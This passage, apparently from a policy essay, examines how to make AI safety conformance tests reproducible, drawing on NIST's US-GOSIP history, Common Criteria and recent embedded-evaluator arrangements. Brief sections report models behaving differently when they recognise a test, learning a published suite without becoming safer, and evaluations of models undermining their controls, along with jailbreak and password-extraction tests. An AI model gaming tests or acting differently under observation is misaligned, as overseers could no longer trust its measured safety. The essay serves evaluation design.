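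Under Kelly and colleagues' strictest score, a model passes a question only if it answers correctly on all four attempts at each of the question's four versions, 16 answers in all. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strictest score, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five reached 100 per cent when one correct answer in 16 was enough.

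The scoring rule can also change which model looks better, and by how much. GPT-6.1 Sol led Gemini 4 Carbon by 96.1 to 95.6 per cent on a single try but trailed it by 79.1 to 80.5 per cent on the strict score, though both gaps are within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

These results concern accuracy on easy questions, not safety, and the questions are unrepresentative because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. But a safety profile needs the same kind of rule for scoring repeated attempts. Two developers could each make ten attempts at every request to the example's filtered product and report different results. One could average the attempts and report 0.6 per cent, while the other could count every request with at least one harmful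 answer and report 5.8 per cent, if the attempts were independent. Both could truthfully write "10" in the form's row for repeated attempts.

The rule must also cover attempts that produce no answer. Anthropic's safety filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 1.6 per cent of attempts at these harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues counted the blocks as failures, which lowered the model's strict score from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent. In a test of harmful requests, a block would normally count as a success. A crash or a lost connection should count as neither a success nor a failure, since counting it as a success would make a developer with an unreliable server look safer.

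### Risks that the questions miss

A precise protocol doesn't help if the suite has no questions about an important risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code lists capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. Prandi and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign each question to items on that list, after checking its choices against experts' labels for 597 questions.

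More than half the questions, 104,640, were about a tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and 56,249 were about discriminatory bias. Only 31 were about cyberattacks, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 about the ability to act autonomously. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. Five of the six were general tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness or common sense, and the sixth was BBQ. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, as well as a specialist biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to their own survey. The zeros mean that a profile can't cover these dangers by requiring the benchmarks that developers most often report, though developers may still test for them in other ways. The count for false statements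 is also generous, because it treats any wrong answer as a false statement and so includes ordinary exam questions.

New tests have filled part of the gap. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI, formerly called CAISI, is the AI testing centre at NIST. A month later the centre published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives someone with a task, and invited comments until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Both address risks from what people might do with a model. Testing whether a model evades oversight would need a different design, probably one that lets the model act over many steps.

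### What the official guidelines fix

The American government has also drafted general, voluntary guidelines for running benchmarks. NIST announced the draft, numbered AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The network completed its international guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul that July (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). That guidance builds on the American document and still cites the January draft.

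The NIST AI 800-2 draft tells testers which decisions to make and record, but generally not what to decide. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that the draft presents the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement. The argument draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. Its most relevant point here is that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which its developer can then fix or exclude, while the other fails different tasks each time.

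The international guidance is firmer on scoring, and says that testers comparing models should always use the same criteria, instructions and graders. They may vary the prompts and sampling settings when they want to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. This distinction is useful for a profile, but the guidance deals mainly with capabilities. It excludes tests of refusals and of how a model tends to behave, so it has no protocol for the clause on "seriously harmful requests".

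Two testers could follow both documents carefully and still get different results for the example chatbot. One might make a single attempt through the API while the other might make ten through the website, and each could record and justify the choice. In this respect the guidelines resemble a base standard from which a profile could select options.

### The example's last open choices

The last two choices in the example were which version of the system to test and how many attempts to make. The measurements are better grounds for fixing both than the earlier argument, which relied on an invented filter and assumed that attempts were independent.

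ChatGPT's website and API differed enough to reverse their order on SafetyBench, although both gave access to the same model. An actual safety filter could widen or narrow such a gap, and only testing the version that people use can show which. The rule that ties the test to how a developer releases its model should therefore stay, but it should also require testers to use the same route as customers. This is difficult for outsiders. Encarnación and colleagues had to automate web browsers and spread out their requests to collect answers from the website. A profile could require developers to give testers direct automated access to the finished product.

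The independence assumption matters more for the number of attempts. The rate of 5.8 per cent over ten attempts applies only if the filtered product's harmful answers occur at random. If they always came from the same few requests, the rate would stay at 0.6 per cent. Kelly and colleagues' models fell at different points between these extremes. The profile's limit of 1 per cent also lies between the two rates, so the number of attempts could decide whether the product passes, and every tester has to use the same number.

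That leaves one reading of the original five choices for each way of releasing a model. But the evidence shows that there are four more choices: which requests to use, whether to turn search on, how much reasoning to allow, and what instructions to give the scorer. With just two plausible answers to each, there would be 2⁴ = 16 readings again. The profile's writers could settle these choices with a protocol like this one.

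| Setting | Choice in the example profile |
|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 fixed texts in a numbered edition, 200 for each of the five harms |
| System | The finished product, by the customers' route; also with filters off if customers can switch them off; the bare model if people can download it |
| Search and other tools | As customers have them; both on and off if customers can choose |
| Attempts | Ten per request, each in a new conversation |
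| Temperature and reasoning effort | The product's defaults, or the developer's recommended settings for a downloaded model |
| Scorer | Version 2.1 of the named model, with fixed instructions, examples and threshold |
| Score | Share of requests with at least one harmful answer in ten; a block counts as safe, and the tester repeats any attempt that fails for technical reasons |

The writers could put these settings in a separate test specification with its own edition number, since ISO/IEC expects a profile to refer to its conformance tests. The sample form would then need rows for that edition, for search and for the route of access.

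The protocol requires a lot of testing. The imaginary chatbot's customers can switch the filters off, so making 1,000 requests ten times each, with the filters on and then off, produces 20,000 answers. If customers can also turn search on and off, the total is 40,000. The assessment of conformance has to address how much a result might still vary by chance and what margin a developer needs to pass.

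### What a fixed protocol can miss

Two testers can get the same result under conditions that few users ever encounter. The example protocol puts each request in a new conversation, so it would miss a chatbot that refuses at first and gives in after twenty messages. It also uses fixed texts, perhaps all in English. The international guidance warns that some models behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and a well-known fixed suite is easier to recognise. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a related distinction between a model's score on one fixed benchmark and its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

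NIST has taken the opposite approach in another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026). Because requirements and methods differ greatly between fields, the framework gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests", in the words of ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits a hospital that wants to know whether a system works on its own wards, but it suits a profile less well because two developers that design their own tests can choose different requests and different scorers.

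Khan and Hadfield-Menell propose a middle option in which standards bodies would require calibrated judges and numbered protocols without imposing a single benchmark or judge. That would rule out a scorer that labels 97 per cent of answers unsafe, but it might not reconcile JailbreakBench's 12 per cent with StrongREJECT's 45, since each scorer could be applying its own definition correctly. If the profile is meant to make developers meet the same requirement, they all have to use the same definition.

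The case for flexible prompts is stronger in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look harmless. For these tests, the profile could fix the procedure for adapting prompts instead of the prompts themselves. The international guidance suggests dividing the questions into three separate groups: a handful for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Every developer would get the same opportunity to adapt its prompts, and none could adjust them to the questions used for the final score.

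For the chatbot, the profile could add variety to the fixed suite by including four versions of each question, as Kelly and colleagues did, or scripted conversations of several messages. Two testers would still run the same test, but it would cover more of what users do. However, four versions of each request would increase the number of answers from 40,000 to 160,000, and adding a second language would increase it further.

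## Testing a model and deciding whether it conforms

Two testers who follow the same fixed protocol should get nearly the same result, but someone still has to run the tests, decide how many harmful answers a model may give, and explain what a pass proves. NIST faced similar questions with US-GOSIP, because federal buyers had little evidence beyond the supplier's claim that a product met the profile. *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration* (Nightingale, 1991) sets out the testing programme intended to give buyers better evidence.

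### From a test suite to a public register

The programme began with the tests. For each protocol, NIST planned to register a test suite that anyone could read and copy. The tests described what to send to a product and how the product should respond, without depending on any particular test software. A suite had to cover every option in the protocol.

Other organisations turned these descriptions into working test tools. A faulty tool could pass a faulty product, so NIST wanted experts with no stake in a tool to assess it. The experts would select tests, watch the tool's supplier run some of them, and read the logs to check that the tool's verdicts were correct.

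Laboratories needed accreditation too. *GOSIP Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile* (Horlick, Nightingale and Favreau, 1995) required a technical expert to visit each laboratory before accreditation and every two years afterwards, and the laboratory had to demonstrate that it could run the tests. Accreditation lasted one year at a time. A manufacturer could run its own accredited laboratory, though Nightingale let each agency require an independent one. Accreditation meant that NIST had found the laboratory competent, but NIST did not guarantee its results.

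A supplier gave the laboratory its conformance statement and a second form with the practical details needed to set up the tests. The laboratory ran the tests that matched the statement and recorded each result as pass, fail or inconclusive. After successful testing, the supplier could apply to be listed on NIST's public register.

By 1994 the American and Canadian governments and several industry groups had agreed on a joint successor to US-GOSIP that kept its testing programme. *Industry/Government Open Systems Specification Testing Framework* (Favreau, 1994) lists what a register entry contained, including the product's release, its hardware and the laboratory that had tested it, so a buyer could check that the version on offer was the one that had passed.

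### Why conforming products needed a second test

Being on this register only qualified a product for the next test, in which it had to work with another product. NIST planned to choose one reference product for each application, such as electronic mail. The reference product had to have passed the conformance tests for everything it implemented and worked with products from at least three suppliers. Where NIST had no reference product, two suppliers could test their products against each other.

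NIST expected conformance tests and tests between products to find different faults. According to Nightingale, failures in conformance testing were likely to be software errors. Problems between products seemed more likely to come from the ranges chosen for parameters, from incompatible sets of protocols, or from one product using an option that the other lacked. For example, if a standard lets developers choose their product's maximum message length, a product that sends 200 characters and one that accepts only 128 can both pass a conformance test, even though the second can't accept the first's message.

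For the second test, the testers first compared on paper what the two products could do, since a product that only sends files needs a partner that can receive them. They then ran the tests that applied to both, including all the mandatory ones. The two suppliers had to agree on the outcome of each test, and the report had to include the cause of any failure.

Success with one partner did not prove that a product would work with every other. NIST claimed only that interoperability tests gave "some evidence", at least for the situations tested, when it described OSINET, an association of users and suppliers that promoted them. Passing an interoperability test without passing a conformance test could even cause harm. Favreau warned that suppliers who patched their products until they worked together might drift away from the standard, which would make it harder for the next supplier who followed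 the standard to connect.

A month after US-GOSIP became compulsory in August 1990, Tech Monitor relayed American press reports that NIST thought its first tests might be incomplete or even flawed. NIST advised buyers to get assurances of compatibility from vendors and expected to solve the problems the following year.

Some gaps remained in 1994. Favreau lists no tests for the security options or for the application that let a user work on a remote computer. NIST could register a product provisionally if the test tool correctly ran at least 60 per cent of the cases in the suite, while full registration required at least 95 per cent. These percentages measured how much of the suite the tool ran correctly, and Favreau saw no clear relationship between them and how much of the protocol the tests covered. As a further safeguard, he told buyers to require in their contracts that every supplier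 involved in a later connection problem help solve it.

### Nothing to connect a chatbot to

If two products kept failing to connect, a buyer under US-GOSIP could complain first to the vendor, then to the testing service, which could remove the pair from its register, and then to NIST, which could observe a new test. The buyer did not need to understand the protocol to complain, because the failure was visible.

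Two chatbots that behave differently give no such signal. If someone asks for help getting into another person's email account, one conforming chatbot might refuse and another might give instructions, and the difference could go unnoticed for months. The person who received the instructions has no reason to complain, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot supplied them.

A profile could follow the network engineers' example by choosing a reference model and comparing every other model's answers with its answers. This test would be quick to run, but it would make the reference model's mistakes part of the requirement. A model that handled a request better than the reference would appear to fail, and the easiest way for a developer to match the reference would be to train on its answers. US-GOSIP's reference product was less of a problem because the product being tested only had to communicate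 with it and could be quite different inside.

It makes more sense to compare the conforming models with one another, because nobody would need to decide beforehand which is best. One tester would run the same suite on all of them under the same protocol and publish how widely their results differ. A large difference would be a reason to find out whether the profile allowed it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

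OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. All six models are now old, but the exercise is still useful as a trial of the method.

In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions and then tried to talk the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got a perfect score, so the test couldn't measure how they differ, though some of their replies did differ. In one case, the hidden instructions told o3 to answer a wrong password with a set phrase. It kept the secret but gave a standard refusal instead, so a scorer that looked only for leaks would have missed that o3 disobeyed an instruction.

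The models differed most clearly on factual questions asked without access to tools such as web browsing. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements. If a profile limited only false statements, a developer could meet the limit by making its model decline most questions, while a limit on refusals alone would reward guessing. A buyer would need to see both scores together to tell that the companies had made different choices.

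OpenAI warned against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison. Each company knew its own models better, and both had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. In one set of conversations, OpenAI took attacks that human testers had found by probing particular OpenAI models and replayed them word for word to other models. Both Claude models did better on these than o3, as OpenAI had expected. An attack designed for one model may miss another's weak points, so a common suite would need attacks developed against several companies' models. OpenAI also found that its automated scorer's errors had affected at least one comparison.

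Under the example profile, a comparison would need more than the required suite, because the pass mark itself keeps measured differences small. Two passing models can differ on at most 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

The tester could therefore add a second set of requests with no pass mark, containing harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and cases where the profile's wording is hard to apply. Suppose one model refuses 10 of 500 harmless questions and another refuses 150. Both conform, but their users get very different service. The developers would have to explain the difference, as in US-GOSIP's tests between products. If both can defend their model's answers from the profile's text, the text allows two readings, which its writers missed. If the difference comes from a mistake in one developer's training, only that developer has to fix it.

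### How many failures a model may have

The example profile limits the rate of harmful answers to 1 per cent, and its test suite has 1,000 requests, each attempted ten times. A request counts as a failure if any attempt produces a harmful answer. But the profile doesn't yet specify whether the limit applies to the rate the tester observes or to the model's true rate, and a model can pass under one reading and fail under the other.

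Under the first reading, the model passes with up to 10 failures. The second allows for luck, since a model with a true rate above 1 per cent will sometimes do well on a particular set of requests. A common way to allow for this is to calculate a 95 per cent upper confidence bound and require it to be below 1 per cent. For *k* failures in *n* requests, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

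The left side is the probability of *k* failures or fewer if the true failure rate is *p*. With a true rate of 1 per cent, a model would have four failures or fewer 2.9 per cent of the time, and five or fewer 6.6 per cent of the time. Only the first figure is below 5 per cent, so the second rule allows up to four failures.

| Failures in 1,000 | Observed rate | Upper bound | Observed rate at most 1% | Upper bound below 1% |
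|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | Pass | Fail |
| 7 | 0.7% | 1.31% | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% | Pass | Fail |
| 11 | 1.1% | 1.81% | Fail | Fail |

Even "95 per cent" needs defining, because many statistical programs report a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end. A tester who used the upper limit of that interval would allow only 3 failures.

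The choice of rule determines who bears the risk of an unlucky sample.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing with up to 10 failures | Chance of passing with up to 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Over 99.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.5% | 98.7% | 44.0% |
| 1.0% | 58.3% | 2.9% |
| 1.5% | 11.7% | 0.08% |

Under the lenient rule, a model with a true failure rate 1.5 times the limit still passes about one time in nine. The strict rule almost never passes such a model, but it fails a model at half the limit more than half the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing the strict rule, a developer needs a true failure rate of about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the limit. The strict rule seems the better choice for a safety requirement, because the developer can improve its chance of passing by making the model safer or by paying for a larger test. With 10,000 different requests, the strict rule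 allows 83 failures, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent is almost certain to pass.

These figures are calculated as if the requests were a random sample of the harmful requests people might make. A fixed list written by experts isn't a random sample, so the bound is only a rough guide to the failure rate in use. If a model keeps failing on the same requests, results from repeated runs of the list would also vary less than the table implies.

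Totals can also hide a weakness in one kind of harm. The suite has 200 requests for each kind, so a model could pass the lenient rule with all 10 of its failures in fraud, a rate of 5 per cent. Applying the strict rule to each harm separately would not work with so few requests, because even with no failures in 200, the upper bound is 1.49 per cent. It takes 299 requests without a failure to bring the bound below 1 per cent.

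A developer could also keep testing until its model passed. Under the strict rule, a model with a true rate of 1 per cent has about a 25 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten tries if the tester draws new requests each time. The profile should therefore require the developer to register each test before running it and to report every result.

### Common Criteria, a precedent from computer security

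Governments have used profiles to judge products that have no other product to connect to. In the 1990s, security agencies in North America and Europe merged their rules for evaluating computer products into the Common Criteria, so that a vendor would not need a separate evaluation in each country. The Common Criteria contain a catalogue of security requirements, many with blanks. For example, one requires a product to react after a certain number of failed logins but leaves the number blank.

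A *protection profile* selects requirements from the catalogue for one type of product, such as firewalls, and can fill in their blanks. The vendor writes a *security target*, which describes how its product meets those requirements. Without a protection profile, the vendor decides what the security target will claim, so two firewalls could be certified at the same level for different sets of functions. This was one reason the American scheme moved, from about 2009, towards accepting only evaluations against protection profiles it had approved.

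An accredited laboratory carries out the evaluation, and a national body reviews the work before issuing a certificate. Laboratories follow a common methodology, and many newer protection profiles also specify what to test for each requirement. This guidance leaves a laboratory less freedom than a general instruction to check that logins are secure.

Direct evidence that laboratories reach the same verdicts is scarce, because a vendor normally pays for one evaluation by one laboratory. In 2014 the participating governments narrowed the certificates they would accept from one another, mostly to those based on jointly written protection profiles and those at the lowest levels of scrutiny. They wanted results that were easier to compare and reproduce, which suggests that general criteria had not been enough. The administrators of an AI profile could collect better evidence by sending the same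 models to two laboratories and publishing how often their verdicts differed.

A certificate's usefulness also depends on the profile used in the evaluation. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002 against a protection profile designed for users who were not hostile. Anyone who connected the system to the internet also needed protection against hostile people, which the profile did not cover.

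### Who would check the developers

AI has assessors but does not yet have a network of laboratories like US-GOSIP's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) described assessments arranged through individual contracts. The public could rarely see the terms, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. The paper proposed four levels of assurance. The first matches the best practice at the time, and the second requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

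Some assessors gained better access that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

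A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

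The four assignments differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of them.

| Assessor | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up the company's research | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto; METR can disclose that it did |
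| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, under agreed limits | Whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them or their successors | Public reports; Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Findings for the company and the public |

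In METR's first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they have to take on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning themselves.

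These arrangements suit open-ended investigation, but they don't show whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models meet the same requirement, because the assessors are asking different questions at the two companies. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

A profile could give all resident assessors the same narrow task. They could check the answers on the conformance form that outsiders can't verify, such as the number of attempts and the scorer's version, and confirm that the model tested was the model released. They could also rerun part of the suite, much as NIST's assessors watched a selection of tests. The redactions that METR accepted would matter less here, because these facts are not sensitive.

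To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic wants them to hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, while OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules don't stop a developer from choosing an assessor it expects to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and a public body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

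### What a pass leaves open

A pass applies to the version tested, and AI products change constantly. Network suppliers had the same problem, even with fewer releases. According to alvestrand.no's *X.400 products are conformance and interoperability tested*, outside tests of electronic mail products were so expensive that vendors usually did not repeat them for each release. US-GOSIP allowed a supplier to register a modified product without a full retest if the changes counted as ordinary software maintenance. Such an exemption is riskier for AI, because further training for one purpose can alter a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

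Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings state the conditions under which they apply and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The example profile could require the full test suite after any further training of the model and a shorter test after a change to the filters. It would need to define both kinds of change, or developers would classify the same changes differently.

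A pass is also weak evidence that a model conforms if the model has learned the test. NIST could safely publish its suites because a network product that responds correctly to a test message usually contains the function being tested. A language model can learn to refuse 1,000 particular requests without becoming more likely to refuse similar ones. Developers can cause this without intending to cheat, if copies of the suite end up in the training data or if engineers keep adjusting the model until its score improves.

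An assessor can check for this by also testing the model on a second, secret set of requests. Suppose a model fails on 2 of the 1,000 published requests and on 15 of 1,000 secret ones of the same kind and difficulty. If the model were equally safe on both sets, chance would produce a gap that large in that direction less than once in 800 trials. The assessor would have to replace the secret set from time to time, because a developer can record requests that run through its own servers.

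Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research reports from its earlier work with OpenAI. The result then shows only how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Assessors can make tests more like ordinary use, or sample real conversations where privacy rules allow. Neither method rules out that the model believed it was being tested. The register entry for a conforming model should at least state whether the assessor looked for signs that the model recognised the tests, and what they found.

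Even a perfect test of the released product would come too late for some risks. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a developer's own staff may use a dangerous model long before the public can, and that recent incidents arose well before the stage at which outsiders have usually tested. The example profile applies to a chatbot that customers use, so a developer could follow it exactly without testing anything that happened inside the company before release.

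## Getting developers to use the profile

A developer can ignore a profile and its tests unless a customer or a government gives it a reason not to. The American government backed US-GOSIP with its buying power and still failed to persuade many of its own network managers to use it.

### The federal requirement, 1986 to 1998

In September 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, brought together federal agencies that wanted a common way to buy OSI products. Nineteen organisations took part, according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*. The Defense Department became a major contributor, even though it had paid for the development of TCP/IP, the protocols on which the Internet runs. In July 1987 an assistant secretary of defense wrote that the department would accept OSI alongside TCP/IP once the profile became a federal standard, and would make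 OSI its only mandatory choice two years later.

NIST adopted the profile in February 1989 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 146, and agencies had to specify it in purchases from 15 August 1990. The second version, FIPS 146-1, followed in April 1991, and its additions became compulsory in October 1992.

By 1993 the government had doubts, and the White House budget office asked NIST to set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel, a group of nine officials from federal agencies. The panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, and that agencies should weigh interoperability, existing equipment, cost and the products on the market (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, 1994).

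The panel's draft drew 81 comments. American organisations favoured it by two to one, foreign organisations opposed it by three to one, and most standards bodies objected strongly, according to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, which panel member Milo Medin presented in March 1994. Only a few federal agencies commented, although the rule applied to them.

The requirement ended in May 1995, when NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) let agencies choose among open standards, including the Internet's. NIST withdrew FIPS 146-2 in November 1998. By then a 1995 law had directed agencies to use standards from voluntary industry bodies, as NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* explains.

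### Ways round the requirement

In the month the requirement took effect, Cerf and Mills tried to correct a "common misunderstanding" that every agency had to move to OSI at once. The rule covered only new networks and major upgrades. An agency that added a few compatible machines to an existing network could carry on as before.

Even where the rule applied, an agency could also buy other protocols, and NIST expected to allow this "for the indefinite future". Agency heads could grant waivers, which they had to justify publicly. But an agency's management decided whether the profile applied to a purchase, and if it decided that the profile did not, the agency needed no waiver and did not have to publish a justification. NIST could not enforce the rule and left enforcement to each agency's ordinary planning and purchasing.

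This leniency was reasonable because OSI's standards for routing, network management and directories were unfinished in 1990, and agencies needed working networks in the meantime. But the terms also let an agency obey the rule without using OSI at all.

Bill Nowicki worked on TCP/IP at the computer maker Sun Microsystems in the 1980s. In Nowicki (2022), *GOSIP & compliance*, he recalled Medin telling him over lunch that a supplier had to show it could provide OSI, but that the government customer did not have to buy it. Medin's description is looser than FIPS 146, under which agencies had to specify the profile when they bought equivalent functions. In the same email exchange, Andrew Malis recalled writing a plan to move a military network to OSI. He was sure the plan was shelved once the requirement for one was met.

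### What agencies bought and used

Expectations had been high. Tech Monitor reported in August 1990 that the market could be worth over $1 billion by 1993. *GOSIP Overview*, a government contractor's guide for managers, said suppliers would need conforming products to get a share of the $22.5 billion the government expected to spend in fiscal 1992.

Worldwide spending on OSI products reached $550 million in 1991, compared with $1.2 billion for TCP/IP, according to Commerce Department estimates in NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992). OSI had almost a third of the combined total, which is more than its later reputation suggests. But these figures measure sales to all customers, not how many federal offices ever sent a message over OSI.

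Other evidence suggests that few did. Nowicki described Sun's revenue from OSI as "fairly trivial". The company's marketing staff called the product "strategic", a word that became a Silicon Valley joke for anything that a powerful person liked and nobody bought. In 1994 Tech Monitor cited observers who believed that agencies had not unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought to meet the requirement. This evidence comes from a supplier's recollections and the trade press, and neither provides a count.

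### Why the mandate failed

The simplest explanation is a lack of products. The government had hoped that a guaranteed market would make suppliers build them, but *GOSIP Overview* found only "a smattering" of certified products after the requirement had begun, and called them immature. As of 1992, the military's testing centre had certified one product for the 1984 version of OSI's electronic mail standard. Agencies that found nothing suitable kept their old networks, which left suppliers with few orders and little reason to build more products.

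TCP/IP, meanwhile, came free with Sun's operating system, partly because of the government. Its defence research agency, DARPA, had paid in 1981 to have TCP/IP included in a version of the Unix operating system that was widely used in universities (Mulvenna and Boland, *Data Communications Strategy*, 1996). Students learned it and took the knowledge to their employers. One part of the government was therefore trying to create a market for OSI after another had spent years subsidising its competitor.

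The Internet's existing users also put OSI at a disadvantage, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. The Internet linked about 5,000 networks and a million computers in 1992, and about 40,000 networks and 20 million users by January 1996. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, an industry group formed to promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for its office network in 1987, because its Sun computers did not yet support OSI.

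An earlier federal mandate suggests that weak enforcement was another reason agencies avoided OSI. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) reports that DARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its research network on 1 January 1983, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected, and they did. An agency that avoided OSI in 1990, by contrast, still had a working network.

Tougher enforcement probably would not have saved US-GOSIP, though. Stricter checks on purchases would probably have led agencies to buy more products they never used. A rule requiring agencies to use the products could have forced them to replace working systems with immature ones. Scott Bradner, a columnist active in Internet standards, thought the engineers had already decided. He wrote in Bradner (1994), *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, that they "have been voting with their designs for quite a while".

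Russell puts more blame on OSI itself. Anyone with an interest could join its committees, and competing companies used the meetings to protect their own products. Delegates argued over the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". When computer makers and telephone companies could not agree on a design, they kept both as options. In 1989 an OSI supporter, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

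This explains the delay better than it explains the choice of TCP/IP. OSI was better in some ways that mattered. Its addresses had 160 bits to TCP/IP's 32, and NIST warned in 1992 that TCP/IP was running out of addresses. When some of the Internet's leaders suggested borrowing from OSI to fix this, hundreds of engineers protested and removed those leaders. The most important causes seem to be the missing products, which resulted from OSI's slow committees, and the growing number of Internet users, with weak enforcement making both harder to overcome.

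### How much of this applies to other profiles

The selection of options is not the cause of the failure in any of these explanations. The officials who ended the mandate still supported profiles. NIST planned to write more of them, and Medin, who welcomed the end of the mandate, was already working with others on profiles for the Internet's protocols (Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*). The failure is mainly evidence against forcing buyers to adopt a particular family of standards when a cheaper one already met their needs.

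But falling behind technology may be a general weakness of profiles. A profile selects from existing standards, and technology moves on while the profile is being approved and made compulsory. This happened to two federal profiles within a few years, the one for OSI and FIPS 192, which the government adopted in December 1994 for a service to help the public find official information. FIPS 192 relied on a standard from 1992, before most people had heard of the Web. Little software supported it, and what there was cost $15,000 to $25,000 per server, according to Route Fifty's *Out of step* (1996). Inexpensive Web products were appearing at the same time.

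A developer could adopt an AI safety profile without asking its customers to replace anything, because a chatbot that passes a common test can still answer the same people through the same app. But TCP/IP spread because a company that joined the Internet could reach everyone already on it. A developer gains nothing comparable when a rival's chatbot conforms to the same profile, so the pressure to adopt it would have to come from elsewhere.

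### Government purchasing

A government could buy only AI models that conform to the profile. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the federal government was the largest single buyer of networking products in 1990. Its share of the general-purpose AI market is smaller, as most sales are to businesses and consumers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered its chatbot to federal agencies for $1, so neither can have been relying on immediate revenue from those sales. A developer that refused the profile would lose government customers and perhaps some prestige, but could still sell to everyone else.

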